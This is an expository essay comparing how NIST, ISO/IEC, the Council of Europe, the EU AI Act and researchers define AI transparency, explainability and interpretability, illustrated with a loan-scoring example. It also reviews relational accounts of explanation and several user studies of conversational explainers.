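The principle of knowledge limits concerns cases that a system should not judge. A system that identifies birds, for example, should report that it found no bird when shown a picture of an apple. The loan formula in the running example has no such safeguard. If the applicant left the income box blank and the lender's software read the blank as zero, the formula would give her 450 points and the lender would refuse her, when it should have asked her to complete the form.

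Phillips and colleagues acknowledge a tension between making an explanation accurate and making it meaningful. A full account of a system may be useless to most people, while a short one leaves things out. They compare this to a neuroscience professor describing a finding in technical detail to a colleague and much more simply to her parents. They therefore allow the standard of accuracy to vary with the level of detail. This is sensible, but it leaves open when a simplified explanation becomes false. In 2021 researchers were still working out how to measure either accuracy or meaningfulness.

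The four principles treat both "how" and "why" as explanation, whereas the framework separates them. Phillips and colleagues define an explanation as evidence, support or reasoning about either an output or a process. Their "meaningful" principle covers much of what the framework later called interpretability. A contract that requires a system to be "explainable according to NIST" is therefore ambiguous. Under the 2023 framework, the system would need an account of its mechanism. Under the 2021 principles, it would need an accurate and understandable account of either its mechanism or its output, and it would also have to recognise its limits.

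### Three answers to the refused applicant

The lender in the running example could write a different letter for each of the framework's three properties.

A letter about what happened would tell the applicant that a formula gave her 510 points based on her income, late payments and years at her current address, and that the lender refuses everyone below 560. It might also name the department that chose the cut-off and the office that handles complaints. She still wouldn't know which of the three facts hurt her score.

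A letter explaining how the lender reached its decision would show the calculation line by line, from the 500 points every applicant starts with to her 510. She could use it to check the lender's records. If she has never paid late, she could show that her score should have been 590 and that she should have got the loan. But she may still have no idea what a score of 510 indicates about her.

A letter explaining why would begin with the purpose of the score, which is to judge whether an applicant is likely to repay. The lender thinks people who have paid late before are more likely to do so again, and this applicant has paid late twice. Someone with her income and address but a clean record would have got the loan. The letter needs no numbers. From it, she can learn that her payment record is keeping her from getting the loan, and that once the record is clean, she can qualify without earning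 more or staying longer at her address.

The lender could send any one of these letters without the others, and each would leave her with questions that another would answer.

### From minds to systems

Broniatowski argues that explainability and interpretability are distinct requirements for machine learning systems because people form two kinds of mental representation. That conclusion does not follow from the psychology alone, since a single display can give rise to both representations. Someone who reads minus 3.2 degrees on a thermometer comes away with an exact number and with the gist "freezing", but nobody would say that the thermometer therefore has two separate properties.

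His examples let him move from claims about minds to claims about systems, because they show that a designer can provide for one representation without the other. The developers of the antibiotics system could show the doctor a list of weights or a list of consequences, and a doctor who saw only the weights would have to work out the consequences herself. Similarly, a car maker can add an ice warning to the temperature display. These are different things to build, which is enough to justify two design requirements.

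Broniatowski writes that explainability and interpretability depend on the user and the use as much as on the system, so examining the system alone is not enough to establish them. A list of weights may mean a great deal to a doctor trained in statistics, while a warning about resistance means nothing to a patient who has never heard of it. Similarly, NIST calls all seven characteristics in its framework "socio-technical", meaning that they involve people and organisations as well as software.

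The objection is much weaker on this understanding, but the definitions become harder to apply. To certify that a system is interpretable in NIST's sense, an auditor has to specify who will interpret it, and a system that is interpretable to loan officers may not be interpretable to applicants.

### Keeping "how" and "why" apart

For a system as a whole, the two questions are easy to separate. The loan formula works by adding and subtracting points, and its purpose is to avoid loans that people will not repay. Someone could know either fact without the other.

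"How" and "why" are much harder to separate for a single decision. "Because you paid late twice" is a good answer when the applicant asks why the lender refused her, but the lender has to look at the calculation to know that it is true. Most of the "why" letter is the "how" letter without the numbers. The only part that does not come from the calculation is the lender's justification for counting late payments, which is that late payers are more likely to default. NIST's definition of interpretability does not separate this justification from the rest of the letter.

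The same thing happens in one of Broniatowski's examples, in which an algorithm recommends rejecting a rental applicant. The interpretation is that she is a risk because she has no rental history, and that she can improve her chances by building one up. The explanation is that the model puts her values into an equation and gets a probability below its threshold. Broniatowski allows, however, that an analyst who studied the equation might notice that rental history contributed most to the result, and that a person explaining the rejection might just tell her that she has no rental history, which would make the explanation the same as the interpretation.

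His wording shows how hard it is to keep explainability and interpretability separate. At one point he writes of the explanation for "why a particular classification decision was made", although the framework uses "why" for interpretability. In a footnote he uses "explainability" to cover both explanation and interpretation. Ordinary English doesn't settle which term "why" belongs to, and the Council of Europe assigns "why" to explainability and "how" to interpretability.

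The check-engine light example is ambiguous, because whether a message is an explanation or an interpretation depends on what the listener has to do next. To the driver, "irregular fuel flow" describes a mechanism, which makes it an explanation, but the mechanic can treat the same words as the gist, or interpretation, because they tell her which part of the car to look at.

### Deciding whom to serve

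That dependence on the listener is also the best reason to keep NIST's distinction. The distinction makes designers consider who will read what they produce, though it may not divide every sentence about a decision neatly into two kinds.

Broniatowski writes that developers who know little about lending or medicine can use a detailed account of the mechanism to check that a model meets its accuracy target, but they may not see what that target means for the people who use the model. Users who know the field but not machine learning tend to find the same account confusing. Only someone with both kinds of knowledge can readily work out what the mechanism means. A team told only to "make it explainable" could produce a chart of weights, approve it because everyone on the team can read it, and leave the loan officer no better informed.

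The team also needs a separate test for each requirement. It can test an explanation by asking an engineer to reproduce an output or find a fault. It can test an interpretation by asking a loan officer what she would do next and whether that fits the system's purpose. Broniatowski hopes that separate definitions will eventually lead to separate standards and measures that regulators could use. He also compares the two terms with "flexibility" and "resilience" in engineering, which have proved difficult to measure in a standard way after two decades of research.

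The distinction does harm if designers assume that each audience needs only one kind of answer. Broniatowski writes that explanations are typically more appropriate for technical practitioners. But an applicant who suspects a mistake in her file needs the calculation, however little she knows about models. Regulation B, an American credit rule that Broniatowski quotes, already requires a lender that refuses an application to give the principal reasons and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Those factors are part of the mechanism, and most of the people who receive them have no technical training. A lender could serve all its applicants by putting the late payments at the top of the letter and the calculation on the back.

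## Rival definitions in ISO standards, European texts and research

NIST treats transparency, explainability and interpretability as three separate properties. Several other sources use one of these words as the general term and include others under it. The general term is transparency for the Council of Europe and the EU, explainability for ISO, and interpretability in a well-known research taxonomy.

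### Transparency as the general term

In the explanatory report to its AI treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) describes explainability and interpretability as "two important aspects" of transparency. Transparency here means that the appropriate people can both obtain and understand information about how a system operates and makes decisions. A lender that published an incomprehensible file would therefore meet only the first requirement. The report also lists many kinds of information to disclose, such as the system's purpose, its known limitations, its training data and how far it automates decisions.

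The Council of Europe defines explainability as the capacity to explain why a system produced an output, and interpretability as the ability to understand how it did so. NIST reverses the two definitions.

The definitions are less opposed than that suggests. The Council of Europe's example of explaining "why" is a list of the factors a system considers. The lender in the running example would list income, late payments and years at the current address, which NIST would count as part of the mechanism, or the "how". The Council of Europe also describes interpretability as understanding how the system reaches its decisions, which is close to what NIST calls explainability. It then adds, after "in other words", that interpretability is how far experts and non-experts can understand the system's outputs, which is close to what NIST calls interpretability. These are different things, because an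 applicant can understand that 510 is a failing score without knowing where it came from.

The Council of Europe makes explainability subject to technical feasibility and acknowledges that even a system's designers often cannot trace the exact path to an output. It also states that its explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, so a court could read "transparency" differently.

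The EU's definition comes from an expert group appointed by the European Commission. The group's 2019 ethics guidelines made transparency one of seven requirements for trustworthy AI and divided it into traceability, explainability and communication. The group wanted transparency about "the data, the system and the business models", according to a passage quoted in PANELFIT's *Transparency*, a page from a research project on data protection. The last item could matter to the refused applicant, since an account of the lender's business model might cover its choice of 560 as the cut-off.

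*Recital 27* of the AI Act summarises the guidelines. Recitals introduce an EU law and help people interpret it, but they impose no duties of their own. This one keeps traceability and explainability, and specifies that people should be told when they are dealing with AI, deployers what the system can and cannot do, and affected persons what their rights are. It does not mention interpretability.

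The binding wording, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, covers high-risk systems, a legal category that includes most credit scoring. Providers must make these systems "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The deployer therefore interprets the output, as in NIST's definition. The instructions for use must also describe, "where applicable", any technical features that provide information relevant to explaining the output. The article does not define "interpret" or "explain". A natural reading is that the instructions should explain to a loan officer what a score of 510 means and describe any built-in tool that shows what produced it. If the system has no such tool, the provider may have nothing to describe.

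Article 13 addresses the needs of deployers rather than applicants. Under Recital 72, deployers should also be able to understand how the system works, which seems to require more than making sense of its output.

People who turn these texts into checks have to decide what the words mean. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes an assessment scheme that divides transparency into explainability, traceability, disclosure and interpretability. Its check for explainability is titled "Local interpretability", and one of its checks for interpretability is whether the provider has explained technical terms. A glossary would therefore count towards interpretability, and an account of how the model reached one decision would count towards explainability.

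### Explainability as the general term

ISO writes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In the technical specification TS 6254, published in September 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field. The specification uses "explainability" as an umbrella term for methods that others discuss under "interpretability" or sometimes "transparency", because it is meant to help people comply with regulations, whichever term those regulations use.

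Under TS 6254, an AI system is explainable if it "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons" for its behaviour. The definition uses neither "how" nor "why", although the introduction refers to understanding how systems make decisions. An earlier ISO definition, which the technology industry association ITI (2022) adopted, called a system explainable if it could express the important factors behind its results. That definition was meant to answer "why", without arguing that the result was the best one. The newer wording no longer requires the system to express anything, so a formula simple enough for a loan officer to read could qualify without an accompanying explanation.

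A March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC (2025) specification defines an explanation as a reason someone has expressed in a way humans can understand, and an interpretation as a reason a person has understood, though the wording may have changed before publication. If a lender writes "Two late payments took 80 points off your score", that is an explanation, and the applicant has an interpretation once she understands it. A loan officer who works out the same reason from the formula has an interpretation without being given an explanation. The draft separates the terms by whether someone is giving a reason or understanding it, whereas NIST separates them by what a person learns.

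The draft also divides reasons into two kinds. A rationale identifies what affected the system's decision, while a justification gives information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not that information affected the system. Either can become an explanation, so an explanation in the draft's sense need not name anything that led the system to its output.

The draft has no entry for interpretability alone, but it defines "intrinsic interpretability" as a property of models whose criteria and decision process are intelligible from their structure or content. The draft notes that millions of parameters are not usually intelligible, so access to a model is not enough. It also gives "black box" two meanings. A closed box lets outsiders obtain only its outputs, as with the loan formula on the lender's private server, which is still intrinsically interpretable. An opaque box lacks intrinsic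 interpretability, as a neural network usually does even if anyone can download it.

ISO defines transparency separately from its umbrella term. ISO/IEC 12792, a standard published in November 2025, defines it as stakeholders receiving relevant information about a system (ISO/IEC, 2025), which is close to what the OECD calls disclosure. The standard sorts this information by whether it concerns the system's social and environmental context, the system itself, its models or its datasets. A company could follow this standard and still need TS 6254 to help it explain a system's decision.

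### Interpretability as the general term

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, puts interpretability at the top and divides it into transparency and post hoc explanations. Transparency concerns how a model works, and Lipton distinguishes three levels of it:

- Simulatability applies to the whole model. A person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
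- Decomposability applies to the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. People understand how it behaves and can, for example, prove that it will settle on a single solution.

The loan formula is simulatable, since anyone can check the applicant's 510 on paper. If the lender added 5,000 more inputs, each input might still make sense, but nobody could work through the whole formula in reasonable time. If the lender then replaced income and late payments with complicated combinations of the two, the formula would lose decomposability too.

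Lipton uses cases like these to reject the common claim that linear models, which add up weighted inputs as the loan formula does, are always more interpretable than neural networks. A compact network can be easier to follow than a huge list of rules. Even a readable weight can mislead. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

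Post hoc explanations give people other information from a model, through text, visualisations, accounts of a single prediction or similar past cases. They can be useful without revealing how the model works. Lipton observes that if humans are interpretable at all, it is in this sense, because people may decide by one process and explain by another. Other researchers, notably Cynthia Rudin, use "interpretable" more narrowly and separate interpretable models from explanations of opaque ones.

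Lipton's transparency depends on whether a person could follow how a model works, not on whether information about it is disclosed. A simple formula that a lender keeps secret is therefore transparent in his sense, but not under the OECD or ISO definitions. A large neural network can be thoroughly documented and still fail all three of his tests.

Lipton also argues that "interpretability" covers several distinct concepts, and that researchers want it for purposes as different as trust, fairness and finding causes. His argument is a reason to doubt that any of these umbrella terms names a single idea. He sorts the concepts into a taxonomy and asks anyone who claims that a model is interpretable to give a specific definition first.

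Lipton's taxonomy is easy to misremember. In *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025) warned that inconsistent terms cause misunderstandings, but they also credited Lipton with a taxonomy with explainability at the top and transparency and interpretability below it. In footnotes to a corrected copy released later, they explain that Lipton's top term is interpretability, and that the chapter's "interpretability" mostly means his post hoc explanations. They also acknowledge that the chapter took a definition of interpretability from two other researchers and presented it as a definition of explainability.

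The footnotes also do not resolve the difference between Kieser and colleagues, who describe transparency mainly as the disclosure of technical properties, and Lipton, who uses the word to mean understanding the mechanism. Kieser and colleagues made these mistakes while writing about terminology, so a busy official or engineer could easily make them too.

### The definitions side by side

| Source | General term | Transparency | Explainability | Interpretability | How or why |
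|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | None; pairs transparency with explainability | Disclosing that AI is in use and how the system works in general | Affected people can understand how an outcome came about | Not in the principle | Explainability: how |
| UNESCO | None; pairs transparency with explainability | Appropriate information, including an explanation in serious cases | People can understand outcomes and each building block | No separate definition in the principle | Explainability: mostly how |
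| NIST, 2023 framework | None; three properties | Information about the system and its outputs is available | A representation of the system's mechanisms | The meaning of an output, given the system's purpose | Explainability: how; interpretability: why |
| Council of Europe | Transparency | People can obtain and understand information about the system | Capacity to explain outputs | Ability to understand workings and outputs | Explainability: why; interpretability: how |
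| ISO/IEC | Explainability, with transparency defined separately | Stakeholders receive relevant information | An audience can comprehend the reasons for behaviour | "Intrinsic interpretability" in the draft: an intelligible model | Explainability: why in the earlier definition, "reasons" in 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Transparency | Traceability, explainability, awareness of AI, and information for deployers and affected people | Part of transparency; recital 27 gives no definition | Article 13 asks that deployers can "interpret" outputs | Recital 72: how the system works |
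| Lipton | Interpretability | Understanding the model's mechanism | No category of that name; post hoc explanations are one branch | The general term | Transparency: how |

Several of these bodies have largely agreed on the OECD's definition of an "AI system". The Council of Europe adopted it partly to harmonise terminology between countries. Governments and companies probably had a stronger reason to settle this definition than others, because it helps decide which products a law covers.

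### One document for two frameworks

A lender can usually satisfy two of these frameworks with one document. For example, a lender that wants to follow NIST's framework and must also obey a national law based on the Council of Europe's treaty could write a file that describes the formula's purpose and data, lists the factors, shows the calculation and explains what a score means. The two frameworks don't conflict, but the lender would need to add an index, because the calculation falls under "explainability" in NIST's terms and "interpretability" in the Council of Europe's.

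NIST's *Crosswalk*, a draft chart, matches labels across several frameworks. It places NIST's "explainable and interpretable" beside the OECD's "explainability" and both terms from the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. It doesn't compare definitions, so a company can use it to find the relevant part of another framework but not to judge whether the same text satisfies both.

Definitions can also change as people copy them into new frameworks. *SCITUS* (2026), which adapts NIST's framework to Canadian rules, gives a single "NIST definition" for explainable and interpretable systems, which is that relevant people can understand the system's logic and outputs. This drops NIST's distinction between how and why a system produced an output. A Canadian firm that relied on this wording might document the model's logic thoroughly without realizing that NIST's definitions also cover what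 the output means to the user.

### Passing one definition and failing another

A combined document doesn't help when two frameworks set different standards for the same statement. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a series of checks. The first refuses anyone with two or more late payments, and only people who pass it go on to the second, which refuses anyone earning less than 35,000. The applicant has two late payments and earns 30,000, so the software refuses her at the first check and never checks her income. But the lender's letter gives her low income as the reason.

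Under the ISO draft, that letter can count as an explanation because it gives a justification: the applicant's income is sufficient for a refusal under the lender's own rules. A justification need not identify what affected the system. Under NIST's 2021 principles, the letter fails on explanation accuracy because it does not reflect the reason for the output. This matters to the applicant because the software will refuse her again even if she finds a better-paid job and reapplies.

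The ISO draft does not recommend such letters. Its listed uses of explainability include finding the causes of an incorrect decision and checking that a system decided for the right reasons, and a mere justification can do neither. But if a contract required only "explainability as ISO defines it", the lender could still defend the letter, so it would be safer for the contract to require a rationale.

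A large neural network whose scores make sense to loan officers might meet NIST's definition of interpretability but not the Council of Europe's, which also covers the system's internal workings. The Council of Europe accepts, however, that this is a matter of degree. A vendor could therefore be right to call the product "interpretable" under NIST's definition, and a buyer who had the Council of Europe's in mind would still feel misled.

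Comparisons between laws have the same problem. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores policies separately on transparency requirements, explainability methods and interpretability for non-experts. A law with detailed rules on documenting data could get the highest score for transparency and the lowest for interpretability if it ignored non-experts. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025), which urges lawmakers to set explicit boundaries between the terms, defines interpretability by what experts in the relevant field can understand and transparency by what people without a technical background can understand. A provision for non-experts would therefore count towards interpretability in the first scheme and transparency in the second.

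So far, failing to meet one of these definitions has few direct consequences, because NIST's framework and ISO's specification are voluntary. That may change in the EU. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) notes that European standards bodies are writing harmonised standards for the AI Act. Once the EU lists such a standard in its Official Journal, regulators will presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. European bodies have already adopted ISO/IEC's general AI vocabulary (2023) as a European standard, but adoption alone does not create that presumption. If a harmonised standard borrowed the draft's definition of an explanation, the difference between a rationale and a justification could affect whether a provider complies with the law.

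### Naming the audience and purpose

Lawmakers could avoid much of this trouble by stating who must be able to understand something and what they need to do with it. Article 13 partly does this by requiring that deployers be able to interpret an output and use it appropriately. A provider can start from that without deciding whether interpretability is part of transparency. NIST's crosswalk summarises an American executive order on AI in federal agencies as calling for systems "understandable by subject matter experts, users, and others, as appropriate", which also identifies an audience without using the disputed terms.

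The Canadian framework *SCITUS* is good evidence for this approach. It merges NIST's two definitions, then calls for technical explanations for reviewers, plain-language explanations for affected individuals and summaries for oversight bodies. A company could follow those instructions even though the merged definition is wrong.

Some researchers include the audience in their definition of an explanation. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, compared four earlier definitions and combined them. In their version, an explanation is information that helps a representative member of a target group understand something, in a particular context and for a particular goal. Their example is a smart coffee machine, whose owner, repair worker and software developer would each need different information. The explanation may come from another system, such as an app that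 shows the owner why the machine did not act on his order.

Leue and colleagues nevertheless want a shared vocabulary, because they think engineers need one to build explainable systems and auditors need one to certify them. Auditors do need more guidance. *Transparent AI* (2025) observes that few regulations define what makes an explanation "sufficient", and an auditor who knows that the audience is loan officers still does not know how many of them must understand a score, or how well. A common definition of explainability would not answer those questions. ISO's refers to "a given human audience" and leaves the rest to whoever applies it. The auditor needs a test and a pass mark, and a regulator could set both for a single duty without first settling the terminology.

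A shared vocabulary is more useful to people who work with many documents, such as a vendor that sells the same model in ten countries or a committee that writes standards. ISO/IEC argues that the common terms in its transparency taxonomy help people with different backgrounds understand one another. For a single duty to one group, a precise purpose is more useful. "Use it appropriately" is too vague to settle whether the lender may cite the applicant's income when its software never used it. If the law instead required an explanation that let her challenge the refusal, the letter would fail whichever definition the lender preferred, because she would be challenging a check the software never made.

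## Explanation as an ongoing relation between people and systems

Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that two late payments took 80 points off her score. The statement is true, and it identifies what lowered her score most. She checks her bank statements and finds that she made one of those payments on time. Once the lender corrects its record, her score rises from 510 to 550, which is still 10 points short of the cut-off. She now has a new question, which is how to earn the last 10 points. Another year at her address or 5,000 more in income would be enough. The lender could not have put this in its first letter, because nobody knew about the mistake yet.

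Exchanges like this one support the relational view that explanation happens between people and systems over time and is not a fixed property of a model. *Explainability Is Not a Feature*, a position paper from the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, argues that researchers keep disagreeing about explainability because they treat it as a technical property. The paper instead describes it as a requirement that depends on people's roles, the decision and the risks. It adds that exhaustive explanations can undermine trust, and that an explainer should choose what to include based on the explanation's purpose.

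People reach this view by studying how humans explain things to each other, by studying how people live with AI from day to day, or by asking who owes an explanation to whom. A reader can accept any one of these arguments without the others.

### How people explain things to each other

Tim Miller's 2019 review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought findings from the social sciences into a field that had mostly relied on researchers' intuitions. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, summarises some of these findings. People select a few causes rather than giving or expecting a complete chain, and they fit their explanation to what they think the other person believes.

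Miller also found that explanations are contrastive, as *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) notes. Someone who asks why something happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else. When the applicant asks "why did you refuse me?", she may mean "when you accepted me last year" or "when you accepted my sister, who earns less". The answer to the first is that she has paid late since then, and to the second that her sister has never paid late. A lender that does not know which contrast she has in mind can easily answer the wrong question.

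Miller still describes explaining largely as a transfer of knowledge from one person to another. Researchers at Constructing Explainability, a research centre in the German cities of Paderborn and Bielefeld, think that this leaves the listener too passive. In their account, explainer and listener build the understanding together, which they call co-construction. It works roughly like this:

1. The explainer starts with a guess about what the listener knows and wants to find out.
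2. She explains something and watches how he takes it. This is monitoring. Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, describe two tools for it: diagnostic questions, which find gaps in his knowledge, and verification questions, which check whether he has followed.
3. She compares what he seems to understand with what she wants him to understand.
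4. She adjusts her help to the difference, perhaps with an example or a smaller step. This is scaffolding, a term from research on how adults teach children. The help lets the listener do slightly more than he could alone, and she withdraws it when he no longer needs it.
5. He replies, and either of them may change what the conversation is about.

The centre's researchers also express this with symbols. Let C stand for what the listener understands, M for the explainer's estimate of C, and G for what she wants him to understand. All three change as they talk. She tries to close the gap between G and C, but she cannot see C, so she has to work with the gap between G and M. If he nods politely at something he has not followed, M will be too high and she will stop too early. Monitoring keeps M close to C. Clark and Krych (2004) found that in ordinary cooperation, pairs of people with no way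 to monitor each other made eight times as many mistakes as pairs that had one.

The last step departs furthest from the definitions in standards and principles, which assume that someone can specify in advance what needs explaining. The centre's researchers imagine a job seeker to whom an algorithm recommends an unusual combination of training courses. He may want a justification so that he can challenge the advice, or he may want to know how to enrol, and he may not know which until he has heard a little about the profession. The researchers also stress that the two sides are rarely equals. For example, a refused loan applicant may not feel free to ask the loan officer a third question, even if the officer is willing to answer it.

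In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, the sociologist Esposito (2023) argues that an opaque model's output can be explained without revealing how the model works. People routinely explain their actions without revealing what their neurons did. They give reasons that the listener can use, and the explanation succeeds if the listener "understands enough to respond, object, elaborate". A lender could likewise explain the output of a neural network that nobody can follow. Esposito accepts that such an explanation will often use different information from the information the network used, which raises the question of whether the explanation has to be true.

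*Emergent not immanent* (2026) takes the relational view further than most. Drawing on the philosopher Karen Barad, it argues that an interpretation of a model emerges from the model, the people, the setting and the tools they use to examine it. That is hard to accept as a complete account of the loan formula, which took 80 points off the applicant's score before anyone asked about it. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that the formula had already deducted the points, but it took a conversation to establish which of them she could do something about.

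### Understanding a system by living with it

People often form their ideas of an AI system gradually, while using it, without asking anyone to explain it. *From explanations to shared understandings of AI*, a 2022 design paper, treats explanation as part of this ongoing relation. It proposes that designers aim for shared understandings, which it describes as situated (belonging to a particular setting), dynamic (changing over time) and performative (taking shape through what people and systems do).

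The paper suggests two strategies, looking across AI and exposing its failures. Both are meant to reveal what a tidy interface hides, such as the infrastructure behind a system and the point of view built into it. A lender that looked across its own system might show applicants that their score depends on records from their banks and a vendor's formula, so that they know where a mistake could enter. To expose failures, it might publish examples of people who were refused because of the formula but went on to repay other loans. Applicants could learn more about the formula's limits from such examples than from an average error rate. They could also get an exaggerated idea of how often it fails, so the lender would need to test how people interpret the examples.

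Murray-Rust and colleagues apply similar ideas to the AI that governments use for tasks such as deciding on benefits or issuing parking fines. They argue that most work on explaining AI is too technical for the public, too narrow because it covers only the model, and disconnected from any chance to change things. For example, a council could publish the accuracy of its number-plate cameras without helping a driver cancel a mistaken fine.

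They define "meaningful transparency" as transparency that relates to people's lived experience, supports action and is technically possible to produce. Timing is part of the first two criteria, so they prefer information at the time of a decision to a report afterwards. The longer people wait for information, the harder it is for them to engage with it, and the longer any damage continues.

People can also act together instead of complaining individually. They may first have to discover that others have had the same experience, and that they belong to a group the system treats unfairly. Murray-Rust and colleagues give the example of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where workers had no way to share information about jobs. A tool called Turkopticon let them warn each other about employers who behaved badly, and they used it to push for better work. They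 learned a good deal about the system they worked in without anyone explaining an algorithm to them.

### Owing someone an answer

The relational view relies on an argument about responsibility to show that anyone has a duty to help people understand, since research on conversation and daily life can only show how understanding grows. Coeckelbergh, a philosopher, begins with two conditions that go back to Aristotle. A person is responsible for an action if she controls it and knows what she is doing. The usual case for explainability rests on the second condition. If a judge lengthens a sentence on the advice of software she does not understand, then in a sense she does not know what she is doing.

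Coeckelbergh adds that the judge is responsible *to* the person she sentences. He can rightly ask her why, and she fails him if she has no answer. If he cannot ask, others may ask for him. This reason for explainability starts with the affected person's claim to an explanation rather than with the decision-maker's knowledge.

Coeckelbergh assumes that only humans can be responsible, so humans owe affected people an answer. Technical explainability matters because it helps humans give one. This may require far less than complete transparency, but the humans must be willing and able to imagine what affected people want to know, and he recommends asking them. By this standard, a loan officer who says "the computer refused you" has failed the applicant, even if the formula is public.

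Coeckelbergh also thinks society should ask whether to allow so much automation in high-frequency trading and some missile defence. Machines there act so fast that by the time anyone can ask why, it is always too late to reconsider.

*Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021) builds on Coeckelbergh's account but disputes part of it, arguing that people's demands for answers from some devices are themselves worth satisfying. The paper suggests that without answers, technology can cut people off from the ordinary practice of holding each other to account. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) quotes the philosopher Santoni de Sio, who holds that explainable algorithms are neither sufficient nor necessary to close gaps in responsibility. It replies that in many cases explainability will still be an effective way to trace who is responsible.

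The loan example supports both. Only the lender's managers can explain why they set the cut-off at 560, but the officer needs the calculation to tell the applicant what lowered her score.

### Margaret and David

In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) apply the relational view to chatbots and voice assistants. They argue that timing, tone and the earlier conversation are part of an explanation and affect whether it works. They illustrate the argument with short stories, which they call composites of interactions that already occur. The stories are meant as provocations and are not data.

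Margaret is 72 and lives alone. Her daughter helped her set up an app that manages her medication. One evening it flags a pattern for her to discuss with her doctor, and she asks what she said that caused the worry. The app lists her fatigue reports (5 of the last 7 days), average blood pressure (142/91) and medication adherence score (61 percent). She reads this twice, puts down her phone, and does not mention it at her next appointment. The answer is accurate, but it makes no use of the app's weeks of messages, which a designer could have used to make the app adapt to the way she talks.

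David is planning a weekend away. He has told a travel assistant that he likes the outdoors, has a small budget and is bringing a child. When he asks why it recommends a certain place, it answers that it put family-friendly parks ahead of cities because he is bringing a child and likes the outdoors. This satisfies David, but he cannot tell whether his preferences shaped the recommendation or the assistant put together a plausible reason afterwards.

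Margaret's story is weaker evidence for dialogue than it first seems. Mathur and Desai acknowledge that technical language may be part of her problem. A better writer could have fixed that without a conversation, perhaps with one plain sentence: "you have been tired most days and have missed some of your pills." David, unlike Margaret, gets an answer in his own terms that draws on what he said before, but he may be worse informed than she is. The stories don't show whether conversation improves understanding, and finding out would take experiments.

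### What people understand after a conversation

In *Can AI explain AI?*, Klowait, Erofeeva and colleagues (2024) recorded 77 people as they tried to work out an unfamiliar AI system in 10 to 20 minutes. One side of the screen showed a simulation in which cartoon cats learned over many generations to dodge falling hotdogs. People could change its settings with sliders, some of which had obscure names such as "Top K". The other side had Pythia, a chatbot built on GPT-4 that had instructions to explain the simulation and could draw on its source code.

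Many participants treated Pythia as something other than an explainer. In one session, a wife wondered whether the AI was playing for the cats or the hotdogs, and her husband asked Pythia who it wanted to win. Pythia answered that it had no preferences and that the AI-controlled cats were getting better at avoiding hotdogs. The wife read out the part about the cats and concluded that the AI "plays for cats". Another pair built a careful experimental routine around the reset button because they thought it locked in their slider settings, when it actually restored the defaults and restarted the simulation. In several sessions, people tried to train the cats with the mouse or the arrow keys and believed that it worked, although these controls had no effect.

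Pythia could have corrected all these mistakes, but it responded only to typed questions, and people who are sure of a theory do not ask about it. Klowait and colleagues conclude that such a chatbot becomes an explainer only when people treat it as a partner. They analysed three recordings closely and had no comparison group, so the study shows how misunderstandings arise, but not how common they are or whether a leaflet would have worked better.

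Fichtel and colleagues tested whether instructions could make a chatbot a better partner in an explanation. They told one version of the language model Llama 3.1 simply to explain, and another to monitor and scaffold the user's understanding. After exclusions, 277 people talked to one of the two about black holes, sleep or the board game Quarto. None of these topics is an AI decision, so the results apply to explanations of AI decisions only by analogy.

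| Result | Basic instructions | Monitoring and scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per participant | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| Rating of the chatbot as a partner (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Correct answers on facts and concepts | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Correct answers on applying the knowledge | 67.0% | 69.5% |

People engaged more with the second version and rated it higher, but on average they understood no more. Results also varied more, with more people doing very well and more doing badly. The chatbot did not reliably simplify its explanations when people signalled that they were lost. Its explanations of sleep and black holes became easier to read, but its explanations of Quarto became about 38 percent more complex, though this comparison comes from only 14 conversations. Both chatbots in these studies are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may well adapt better.

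Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, compared a chat assistant with a fixed page of questions and answers. Their 42 participants predicted bicycle rentals with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data. Everyone could see charts of how each input affected the model's predictions. In the final test, without help, participants were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. They answered 48 percent of the questions about the model correctly (guessing would give 20 percent) and found 33 percent of its weak spots (guessing would give 17 percent). The chat group did no better than the question-and-answer group on any measure. But both groups made only modest use of the help, and a preliminary study this small could miss a real difference. Kruschel and colleagues also cite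 earlier experiments in which people who used conversational tools answered questions faster and understood more than people with static displays, although some worry that fluent conversation makes people rely on a model too much.

The best result for the relational view comes from a study of how people misread explanations. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants saw three standard kinds of explanation:

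- a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit or blame
- a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have altered the result
- a curve that shows how the score would vary with a single input

Participants mostly read correctly what an explanation showed, but they often filled in what it left out without noticing. For example, some took the shape of a curve as evidence of how important an input was. With the loan formula, such guesses are often harmless. Each late payment always lowers the score by 40 points, so anyone who knows what it contributed also knows what removing it would do. In a neural network, an input's contribution and the effect of removing it can be very different, and the chart does not indicate this. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because people need to know the hidden details to read them properly.

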